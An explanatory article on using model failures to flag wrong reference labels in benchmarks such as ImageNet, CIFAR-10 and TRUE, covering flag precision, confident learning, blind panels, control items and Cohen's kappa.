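# Finding wrong reference labels by looking at where models score low, and how often the suspicion is right

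## How a low score can point to a wrong label

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a stored answer called the *reference label* (also ground truth, gold label or answer key). The label can be the category of a photograph, the letter of a multiple-choice option, a human rating of a summary, or a suite of tests that a program has to pass. Researchers run a machine-learning model on the items and report the share of its outputs that match the labels. This scoring treats the labels as true, but people make them, sometimes with the help of software, and some are wrong. A few wrong labels hardly affected scores when models erred often, but they can account for many of the remaining mismatches once a model answers nearly everything correctly. Researchers now use low scores to search for wrong labels.

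In a relativity question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written academic questions, one observer sees four distant stars with the same apparent angle between every pair. An observer in another frame of reference sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ is the angle between stars 3 and 4. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, about 0.59, but got no credit because the answer key gave −√2, about −1.41. Even without knowing relativity, a reader can tell that the key is wrong, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had physicists review such cases, and the reviewer found that the question's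 author had the right algebraic expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line.

### Four causes of a low score

The simplest cause of a low score is a *model error*, where the item is sound and the label is right but the model is wrong. On another question in the same exam, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors.

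A *label error* is a reference label that a careful, competent judge with the needed evidence would reject. The star question has one. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an even clearer example from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. Someone has 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all and 86 candies. How many bags of cookies are there? The correct answer is 14, but the reference label is 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

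An *ambiguous item* has more than one defensible answer, so no single reference label is right. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) distinguishes this from an incorrect label, where one true label exists and the stored one differs from it. Its example of ambiguity is the sentence "They were visiting relatives", where "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective. Expert questions can also be ambiguous, though less visibly. One physics challenge asks for the energy of a system of spins without specifying which of two common conventions applies, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

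Lastly, a low score can come from *faulty grading*, where the scoring program fails to match a correct answer to a correct reference label. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". In physics, a rule-based grader gave no credit to P/(3√6) because the reference was √6·P/18, an equal expression.

The score is identical in all four cases, and model errors can be a small minority. Ansari and colleagues collected 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which the graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. Their reviewers attributed 12 of the rejections to the model, 95 to the grader and 143 to the benchmark, a category that covers both wrong references and ill-posed questions. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and chose the same category for 140 (71%). In 22 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer had blamed the model, so the count of 12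 model errors depends a good deal on how a third reviewer settled those cases.

### From a low score to a flag

The search for label errors has a common outline:

1. Run one or more models on the items and score their outputs against the reference labels.
2. Apply a rule that turns the scores into *flags*. A flag marks an item's reference label as suspect.
3. Give the flagged items to a *panel*, meaning people who judge them again.
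4. Compare the panel's judgement with the reference label. Where the panel rejects the label, the flag was right.

Studies differ most in step 2. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every item that at least one of several leading models got wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on statistics exams, manually reviewed only the multiple-choice questions that at most one model answered correctly. Checking those against the original exam papers turned up two wrong answer keys. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to an earlier question that the model never saw.

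A rule can also use the model's confidence. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, averaged the probabilities that four language models, each with four prompts, gave to each possible label. The task was to decide whether a text is consistent with its source. In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016", and the stored label is "inconsistent". The models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and two experts also judged the text consistent. Where the models' confidence in a different label exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the stored labels were wrong. Klie and colleagues call methods that return a yes or no *flaggers* and methods that return a degree of suspicion *scorers*. With a scorer, someone still has to choose how far down the ranked list to check.

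Two quantities describe how good a flagging rule is. *Flag precision* is the share of flagged items whose reference label is wrong. *Flag recall* is the share of all label errors that the flags catch. Reviewing the flagged items is enough to estimate precision. Recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on errors among the unflagged items. Vendrow and colleagues therefore call their error counts a lower bound. If every model happens to read an ambiguous question the way its author did, the question is not flagged.

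### Why better models give better flags

Take the simplest rule, which flags every item on which one model disagrees with the reference label. Three numbers then fix the precision:

- e, the share of reference labels that are wrong;
- r, the chance that the model disagrees with a wrong label;
- f, the chance that the model disagrees with a right label.

Of all items, a share e has wrong labels, and the model flags a fraction r of those, which makes er. The remaining share, 1 − e, has right labels, and the model flags a fraction f of those by mistake, which makes (1 − e)f. Precision is the first amount divided by the sum of both:

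precision = er / (er + (1 − e)f)

Recall under this rule is r. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 50 wrong labels (e = 5%), and the model disagrees with 90% of the wrong labels.

| Chance of disagreeing with a right label (f) | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | 285 | about 14% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | about 49% |
| 1% | 45 | 9.5 | about 83% |

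The model flags the same 45 errors in every row, but the number of false alarms falls. With the weak model in the first row, a reviewer reads about seven flagged items for each wrong label. With the strong model in the last row, most flagged labels are wrong. A model that guesses at random among four options disagrees with right and wrong labels equally often, so r equals f and the precision is e, the same as for items picked at random.

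The formula is easier to reason with as odds. The odds that a flag is right equal e/(1 − e) multiplied by r/f, so precision depends on the quality of the benchmark as well as the quality of the model. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the precision of the strong model in the last row drops from 83% to about 48%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured these quantities on ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories that people have relabelled from scratch. By the new annotations, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. One older image classifier, a ResNet-50, fails on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Only 3.8% of the images are misclassified by all 66 classifiers in the paper's main group, and 61% of those have a wrong label. These figures imply that flagging only the images that all 66 fail on, instead of every image the ResNet-50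 fails on, cuts f from roughly 20% to under 2%. Recall also falls, from about 63% to about 21%, so most of the wrong labels go unflagged.

A better model can find wrong labels with fewer false alarms. Guo compared the ImageNet classifiers with classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. A typical CIFAR-10 classifier fails on about the same share of mislabelled images as a typical ImageNet one (47% against 53%), but it makes far fewer mistakes on correctly labelled images. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's labels differ from the most common human vote, yet about half of the few images still flagged under the strictest rules had wrong labels (7 of 13 in one case).

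Since f counts every disagreement with a right label, it includes correct answers that a faulty grader rejects. In the physics audit, 143 of the 250 rejections (57%) came from flawed questions or references. A perfect grader would have removed 95 of the other 107, raising the share to 143 of 155, or 92%. Fixing the grader first can be an easier way to remove false flags than finding a stronger model.

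The formula treats every label as either right or wrong, so it has no category for ambiguous items. A study that counts flagged ambiguous items as successes will report higher precision than one that does not. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranked items by suspicion using a statistical model of test responses. It found that items without a stable best answer cluster towards the tail of the ranking and explain much of the drop in precision there.

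The value of r does not always stay at 90%. If a model's training data included test items or their answers (*contamination*), the model can reproduce a wrong key, and the error then goes unflagged. Using several models does not fully solve the problem of false alarms, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models that answer questions about images. When two of them missed a question, they picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% after a random shuffle of the items. "Wrong" here means different from the key, so some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers to badly keyed questions. Three models that agree on an answer different from the key are therefore weaker evidence of a wrong label than three independent opinions would be.

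### What makes a panel's judgement count

A panel that rejects 40% of the flagged labels doesn't show that the flags work, because a strict panel might reject 40% of any labels. To check for this, researchers can mix in *control items*, which are unflagged items that the same panel judges in the same way. If the flags are informative, the panel will agree with the reference label much less often on flagged items than on controls. If the flags are very good, it will rarely agree on flagged items and usually agree on controls.

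Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) compared flagged and unflagged ImageNet labels in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Expert reviewers rejected 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. The flags clearly helped, but the rejection rate for unflagged labels was also high, and checking only the flagged labels would have missed this.

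*From Small to Large* (2026) applied the idea to medical exam questions, using an automated evaluator (a language model that judges whether an answer key is right) instead of a human panel. The evaluator received 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 controls that all twelve had solved. It rejected or questioned the key, and a second automated review upheld the objection, for 65 of the 107, 60 of the 445 and none of the 60. Objections were thus most common on the questions that every model missed, as one would hope if low scores point to wrong keys. But with only 60 controls, finding no objections is still compatible with an objection rate of up to about 5% on such questions, which are also the least likely to have a wrong key.

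Another kind of control item tests the panel itself, using labels that researchers already know to be right or wrong. Guo mixed some of these items with images from a harder benchmark and gave them to one annotator, who accepted every correct label but also accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones. The annotator rejected 41% of the labels on the benchmark images, and correcting for the missed errors raises the estimated share of wrong labels to 57%. The 95% interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, because there were so few controls.

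Controls do little good if the panel knows which answer it is supposed to doubt. In a *blind review*, the panel sees neither the reference label nor the model's answer, or sees both without knowing which is which. Otherwise, reviewers may accept the model's answer because its derivation is fluent, or fail to question the reference label because it comes from a printed key. Nahum and colleagues had their two experts label shuffled items with both the stored and the model's labels hidden. The evaluator in *From Small to Large* saw the key, but not the group a question came from or any model's answer, so that review was only partly blind. The physicists who sorted the 250 rejections saw the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review. Their finding that the model was seldom at fault would be stronger if they had solved the problems first.

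A panel also needs a rule for combining opinions. Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged item to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three supported it. Under this majority rule, a label can be counted as wrong even when the votes are scattered and no alternative wins, so some of the apparent errors may be ambiguous items. Pooling votes removes careless mistakes. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. Pooling doesn't help when an item misleads everyone in the same way. Expert panels are smaller and tend to settle disagreements by discussion, as Nahum and colleagues did, or by a third opinion.

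### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The plainest measure of whether two judges agree is *raw agreement*, the share of items to which they give the same label. Its weakness is that two people who label at random will also agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, it compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement Pₑ that chance would produce, given how often each judge uses each label:

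κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

*VADE* (2026), which describes a system for building finance and law tasks, compares an automated evaluator with human reviewers on 60 answers. The evaluator had passed 30 and failed 30. The reviewers, who did not see its rulings, agreed with 24 of the passes and 25 of the fails, so raw agreement was 49/60, or 81.7%. The reviewers passed 29 answers (24 plus the 5 that the evaluator had failed) and failed 31. Chance agreement is therefore 30/60 × 29/60 + 30/60 × 31/60 = 50%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.817 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.63. The same answers were also broken down into 632 separately scored points, on which raw agreement was 96.7%. Both the evaluator and the reviewers passed more than nine in ten of these points, so chance agreement was about 86% and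 kappa was 0.77.

Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly every label is the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one checklist item, but Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two raters, was only 0.027. Almost all the answers were identical, which left little variation for measuring agreement beyond chance. This matters especially for control items, where a panel should accept nearly every label. A low kappa there doesn't necessarily mean the panel is bad, so it makes sense to report both kappa and percent agreement.

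How often panel members agree with each other, as distinct from how often they agree with the reference label, gives some idea of how far to trust their verdict. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, three crowd workers per item reached 60.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.074, which is close to chance. The two experts, who judged only the disputed items, reached 75.7% and 0.486 independently. After discussing their differences, they reached 93.2% and 0.851, but their judgments were no longer independent, so the earlier figures better indicate how hard the items were.

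## Ten standard image, text and audio test sets, checked by crowd workers

Doubts about benchmark labels first focused on ImageNet. Its builders collected photographs by searching the web for each category name, then asked crowd workers whether each photograph contained an object of that category. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traced systematic label errors to this question. The workers did not know the other categories and had instructions to ignore other objects in the picture, so they could approve a label that did not fit the main subject. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) proposed new labels for the validation set. One photograph labeled "zucchini" also shows broccoli, cucumber, orange, lemon and banana, all of which are ImageNet categories too.

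In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues looked for similar errors in ten of the most cited open datasets (six of images, three of text and one of audio). The labels in these sets come from very different sources. An IMDB film review is labeled "positive" if its author gave the film at least 7 out of 10 and "negative" if the author gave it 4 or less. A 20 Newsgroups message is labeled with the discussion group where it was posted. A QuickDraw doodle is labeled with the word that an online game told the player to draw.

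QuickDraw alone has 50 million drawings, far too many for people to check, so crowd workers saw only items selected by an algorithm called *confident learning*.

### How confident learning works

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out the method in *Confident Learning* (2019). It needs only the reference labels and, for every item, a model's probability for each class. It has four steps:

1. Get *out-of-sample* probabilities, meaning predictions from a model that did not train on the item in question, so that contamination cannot hide a wrong label. The usual solution is cross-validation: split the data into four parts, say, train on three, predict the fourth, and rotate.
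2. Compute a threshold for each class. This is the mean probability that the model gives to the class among the items labelled with it.
3. Find each item's likely label, which is the class whose probability reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable one. If none does, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count the items in a table with a row for each reference label and a column for each likely label. Items on the diagonal have matching labels. Items off the diagonal are the flags.

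Suppose a set has three pictures labelled "cat" and three labelled "dog", and a model gives these probabilities:

| Picture | Reference label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| 2 | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| 3 | cat | 0.25 | 0.75 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
| 5 | dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | dog |
| 6 | dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | none |

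The threshold for cat is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.70, and the threshold for dog is (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.65. Picture 3 has a dog probability of 0.75, which is above the dog threshold, so its likely label is "dog". The counts are:

| | Likely cat | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label cat | 2 | 1 |
| Reference label dog | 0 | 2 |

Only picture 3 is off the diagonal. The model also scores "cat" highest for picture 6, so a rule that flags every disagreement would flag it. The thresholds exclude it because 0.60 is lower than the score the model usually gives "cat" for pictures with that label. If a model is overconfident about one class, that class's threshold is higher too.

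The table also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Each row is first scaled up to sum to the number of items with that reference label, so the dog row becomes 0 and 3. One of the six items is then off the diagonal, which gives an estimate of one wrong label. The 2021 audit used this estimate to set the number of flags, and flagged the items with the lowest *margin*, the probability of the reference label minus the highest probability of any other class. Picture 3 has the lowest margin (0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50), followed by picture 6 (−0.20), so the audit's rule would also flag picture 3. On real data the two rules can flag different items.

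Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that the off-diagonal items are exactly the label errors under certain conditions. One is that the chance of a mislabel depends only on the true class, so that a blurred dog is no more likely to be labeled "cat" than a clear one. Another is that the model's probabilities, even if inaccurate, fall on the correct side of each threshold. Real datasets don't fit either condition well. In the audit, confident learning flagged a cropped picture of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an airplane's cockpit, but people judged both original labels correct.

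### What the crowd workers decided

Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged each item independently. Each worker saw the item alongside clear examples of the labelled class and of the class the model predicted. The two classes appeared in random order, and the worker chose the first, the second, both or neither. Under the three-of-five rule described earlier, "both" did not count as support for the reference label. Workers spent about five seconds on each image, and the checking cost $1,623 in total.

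The workers checked every flag in eight of the datasets. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, they checked a random sample of the flags, and the authors scaled up the result.

| Test set | Items | Flagged | Checked | Labels rejected | Flag precision | Estimated errors in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
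| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups (messages) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
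| Amazon Reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average across the ten sets, workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels they checked, and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. Both averages give each dataset equal weight. The share of checked labels that workers rejected ranged from 15% to 90% across the sets, so the 51% average is a poor guide to how the method would perform on another dataset.

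Some errors are obvious, such as an MNIST 9 labelled 8, a CIFAR-10 frog labelled "cat" and an ImageNet black stork labelled "white stork". But the audit defines errors broadly. Of the 2,916 rejected ImageNet labels, a majority of workers chose the model's class for 1,428, both classes for 597 and neither for 293. The other 598 had no majority. Counting only the cases where a majority found the labelled class absent (1,428 + 293) lowers ImageNet's label error rate from 5.8% to 3.4%.

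This choice affects the text sets even more. The workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 rejected IMDB labels and agreed on the opposite sentiment for only 173, or 0.7% of the set. Five readers can easily disagree about a lukewarm review. The label also records the reviewer's own score, so it may be accurate even if the text reads differently.

### The labels that were not flagged

The audit's percentages count only errors among flagged items, because the workers never saw the rest. The percentages are therefore lower bounds, provided that the workers were mostly right when they rejected a label. To check for errors among unflagged images and test the workers' rejections, the three authors and an experienced data labeller reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images without knowing which were flagged. The sample had one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each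 of the 934 classes that had any. At least two reviewers judged each image. They agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion.

These expert reviewers spent 67 seconds per image, 13 times as long as the crowd workers, and often looked up unfamiliar species. They rejected 41% of the labels on the same 934 flagged images, while the crowd had rejected 453 (49%), so the crowd figures somewhat overstate precision. Crowd workers also tended to accept the model's suggestion when neither option was right. For example, they approved "scorpion" for an image labelled "tick", although the animal is a camel spider, which is neither.

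The experts rejected 16% of the unflagged labels they checked. Because unflagged images make up 89% of the validation set, this adds about 14 percentage points to the 6% already found. The paper concludes that closer to 20% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which would mean that flagging caught only about three in ten errors. This estimate also depends on what counts as an error. In 91 of the 160 rejected unflagged images, the reference label was right but the model's class was also present. Excluding such images from both the flagged and unflagged groups lowers the estimate to about 9%.

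In CIFAR-10, 0.8% of labels are wrong according to the human votes that Guo used, about 50 per picture, while the crowd workers confirmed errors in 0.54%. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the pictures confident learning flags as mislabelled in CIFAR-10 do not closely match those that people recognise as mislabelled.

### When a smaller model overtakes a larger one

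Northcutt and colleagues rescored 34 ImageNet classifiers against the corrected labels, and the overall ranking was largely unchanged. The ranking changed much more on the 1,428 images where the workers had agreed on a replacement label. ResNet-18, a small network, came last by the original labels, matching 6.5% of them, and first by the corrected labels, matching 82.4%. The larger ResNet-50 matched 13.5% of the original labels and 73.7% of the corrected ones. NASNet-large, the best model by the original labels, fell to 29th.

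The authors suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes from the training data, or that years of tuning against the same test set favoured designs that reproduce those mistakes. They did not determine which. The image selection may also favour ResNets, because it includes only images where people approved an alternative label proposed by a ResNet-50.

To see when label errors could change the choice of model, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of originally mislabelled images in the test from 2.9%. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when that share reaches 9%. The paper's summary describes this as an increase of "just 6%", but it means six percentage points, which roughly triples the share. The reversal appears only when the models are scored against corrected labels, so someone using the original labels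 would still prefer ResNet-50.

The 9% figure is hard to reconcile with the accuracies. ResNet-18 leads ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the corrected images, but if these make up 9% of the test, they contribute only about 0.8 points to the overall difference. ResNet-50 normally beats ResNet-18 by around six points on ImageNet, so ResNet-18 would overtake it only when corrected images made up closer to 40% of the test. A similar result for CIFAR-10, where the small VGG-11 overtakes VGG-19, is based on just 18 corrected images. The evidence that the rankings reverse on corrected images is stronger than the evidence that a slightly noisier test would favour the wrong model.

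### Experts review the last ImageNet mistakes

By 2022 the best classifiers matched about 90% of ImageNet's labels, which left few enough misses for experts to review one by one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). The title refers to a photograph of unbaked rings that ImageNet labels "dough" but a model classified as "bagel".

Another study started from cleaner labels than the crowd audit had. For 20,000 of the validation images, an earlier expert panel had reviewed the predictions of about 70 models and listed every class it considered correct. ViT-3B, a classifier with three billion parameters, still gave 676 answers that were not on the lists. The earlier panel had never judged 221 of these.

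The paper's five authors formed the new panel. Each judged all 221 new predictions, and they then discussed every case that was not unanimous. Those in the minority could argue their side, and some people changed their minds. After the discussion they cast final votes and the majority decided, with a tie recorded as "unclear". Sometimes one member had noticed evidence that the other four had missed. For one photograph the model predicted "taxi", though only the yellow paint suggested it. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of that city's taxis, and found the same car model and licence plate design.

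This round cleared 140 of the 221 predictions because the model was right or the reference label was wrong. The panel then reviewed the remaining 536 cases in more detail and cleared another 158, overturning many of the earlier experts' decisions. In total, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) turned out to be correct or unclear answers, or to have a faulty reference label. The model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

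That left 378 real mistakes by the model. The panel called 41% of them major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who understands the classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for a picture of dough. Wrong labels and the model's own mistakes therefore each accounted for many of the low scores on this benchmark.

The proportion was similar in two repeats. A second model, Greedy Soups, made 198 predictions that needed review, and the panel judged 92 (46%) of them correct. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, it judged correct 47 of 100 sampled ViT-3B predictions that had been scored as mistakes.

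The panel was not blind, however. Its software displayed the model's prediction and confidence, along with the labels already accepted, and there were no control items. The authors acknowledge that they never examined images where the models they reviewed gave the same wrong answer as the label. The 44% is therefore evidence about how often an apparent mistake survives careful review, not an error rate for the whole dataset.

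*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) criticised this kind of review as slow and prone to inconsistency, and replaced it with software that sorts mistakes by type. Across many models, the proportion of mistakes that were severe dropped significantly as accuracy rose. Vasudevan and colleagues had judged 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes to be major, against 36% for the more accurate Greedy Soups, but with only two models the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

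### What later re-annotations found

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, tested the 2021 ImageNet estimate much more fully by re-annotating all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every ImageNet object that stood out at first sight. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet category. A third of the images show objects from several categories. The 12% is twice the crowd audit's figure, so "at least 6%" was indeed a lower bound. It is well below 20%, mainly because the paper counts an original label as correct if its object is present, even when there are others.

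The new annotations also cast some doubt on the crowd's corrections. The audit had supplied a single replacement label for each of 1,398 flagged images. EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, matches 56% of those replacements but 70% of the new annotations for the same images. The gap is partly due to the new annotations, which can include more than one correct label per image.

The re-annotation supports part of the 2021 result on model rankings. When an image shows a single category and the old label is wrong, EVA-02 is right 36% of the time and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time. When the old label is right, EVA-02 leads by 97% to 81%. A classifier trained on ImageNet's labels can therefore score higher on ImageNet than a general-purpose model but do worse on the mislabeled images. Over the whole set, the new labels raise the accuracy of the three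 multimodal language models tested by 5 to 6 points, but raise EVA-02's by only 0.05 points.

Even careful re-annotations disagree with each other. Guo compared the 2026 labels with those from 2020 and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. In both sets, 3,008 original labels are marked wrong, while another 2,402 are marked wrong only in the 2026 set and 4,448 only in the 2020 set. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) had already pooled the earlier re-reviews in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. They found that 57% of the validation images had been covered by more than one study, and that the studies all gave the same labels for only a little over half of those images.

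Much of the disagreement comes from the categories. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate ImageNet classes with overlapping definitions. "Tiger cat" should mean a striped domestic cat, but the class contains wild cats and many tigers, even though "tiger" has its own class. In the validation set, every image labelled "canoe" shows a kayak. By the dictionary, those labels are wrong, but Vasudevan and colleagues used the validation images to decide what each class includes, so a kayak counts as a canoe. Volkov and colleagues also rewrote class definitions to fit the images. An error count that defines a class by its labelled examples will miss a mistake repeated throughout the class.

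The annotators were often wrong too. In a case study for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators rechecked difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels. In about half of these cases, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. That is close to the 44–47% that the expert panel cleared in 2022, even though these labels had already been corrected.

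The same errors can also pass into new benchmarks when researchers build harder tests by keeping only the images that models get wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one classifier misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of them come from ImageNet, and Guo found that, by the 2026 annotations, 32% of that half have no correct label among the accepted answers. The benchmark's builders had removed 2,280 doubtful images and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were noisy. ImageNet-A also began as a collection of model failures, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. In a blind check of 200 of its images, one annotator could decide on 140 and rejected the labels of 10% of those, no more than in ImageNet itself.

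## Text datasets re-annotated by experts

A wrong label on a text can be harder to spot than one on a photograph, because it may depend on a single word. In PAWS, a dataset of paraphrases, one sentence describes a man born "with his twin Charles" and its paired version calls Charles his "twin father", yet the pair is labeled "consistent". Someone reading quickly could easily miss the error, so several audits of text datasets have had linguists, lexicographers or the researchers themselves recheck the labels.

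### Two models against the stored labels

Nahum and colleagues used PAWS and three other datasets from TRUE, a collection in which each generated text is labeled as factually consistent or inconsistent with its source. They ran GPT-4, PaLM2, Llama 3 and Mistral on the items, each with four differently worded prompts, but their main results average only the eight probabilities per item from GPT-4 and PaLM2. If p is the average probability of "consistent", the ensemble's label is "consistent" when p is above 0.5 and "inconsistent" otherwise. Its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. For the sentences about Charles, p was 0.04, so the ensemble's label differed from the stored label, with a confidence of 96%.

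The researchers drew 160 random items from each dataset. Two of them acted as the experts and judged every item on which the ensemble contradicted the stored label, however low the ensemble's confidence. They worked blind and then discussed their disagreements. Of the ratings that changed in discussion, 69% went from consistent to inconsistent, because one expert had noticed a contradiction that the other had missed.

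| Dataset | Generated texts | Labels the ensemble disputed | Labels the experts rejected | Share of disputes confirmed | Lower bound on errors in the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia passages | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% | 3.0% |

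By these percentages, the experts sided with the ensemble on 84 of 182 disputed items (46%). The true share may be lower, because the published agreement figures cover 222 items the experts judged, and 84 of 222 is 38%.

The share of flagged labels that are actually wrong can vary widely between datasets. In both BEGIN and PAWS, the ensemble disputed about 17% of the labels that the audit did not change. But the audit confirmed 62% of the ensemble's disputes in BEGIN and only 28% in PAWS, because BEGIN had over three times as many wrong labels.

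The lower bounds in the table account for random variation in which 160 items were picked. The experts judged only disputed items, so the bounds don't account for errors that the ensemble shared with the stored labels, and the study cannot show how often these two experts would have rejected an undisputed label.

Ordinary crowd workers would have been a poor substitute for experts. The researchers hired some with only light screening and rejected 49% of their submissions, often for copied or meaningless explanations. Even among the accepted answers, the majority vote was "consistent" for 76% of the items, about twice the share in the stored labels. When all three workers chose "consistent", both the stored label and the final one were "inconsistent" 38% of the time.

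GPT-4 and PaLM2 answered more consistently across four prompts (kappa 0.71 and 0.75) than Mistral (0.46) and Llama 3 (0.22). These figures measure how little a model's answers change when the question is reworded, which is different from agreement between independent judges. Agreement among the four models was 0.52 on all items and 0.39 on the disputed ones, compared with the experts' initial agreement of 0.49 on the disputed items.

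### Confidence as a guide to wrong labels

To test whether stronger disagreement is a sign of a wrong label, Nahum and colleagues sorted the disputed items by the ensemble's confidence into five bands of roughly equal size (50–65%, 65–80%, 80–95%, 95–99% and above 99%). The share of labels the experts judged wrong rose with confidence. The paper charts the share for each band but gives a figure only for confidence above 95%, where more than two-thirds of the stored labels were wrong. Since 46% of all the disputed labels were wrong, the share in the three lower bands must have averaged only about a third.

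A reviewer who checked only the items above 95% would therefore have about 60% less to read, but could miss up to four in ten of the errors that the full check found. Each band holds only about 35 to 40 items, so the share for each band is imprecise. The trend also appeared for each of the four models, though it was weaker for Mistral.

The researchers repeated the test on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries rated from 1 to 5 for relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency. Five crowd workers and three experts had already rated every summary. Researchers normally use the expert ratings, so this was a simulation. The crowd's median rating served as the stored label, and the experts' median was used to judge whether the label or the ensemble was right. The ensemble, this time GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, flagged a rating only if its own differed by more than one point. Including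 one-point differences would have flagged over half the dataset, and a 4 instead of a 5 may be only a matter of taste.

At every level of confidence, the ensemble was usually closer to the experts than the crowd was, and its advantage grew as confidence rose. The SummEval workers had passed stricter screening and agreed with each other fairly well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa and suited to rating scales, was 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the experts. Yet their ratings barely correlated with the experts' ratings, so agreement within a panel does not guarantee that it judges the labels well.

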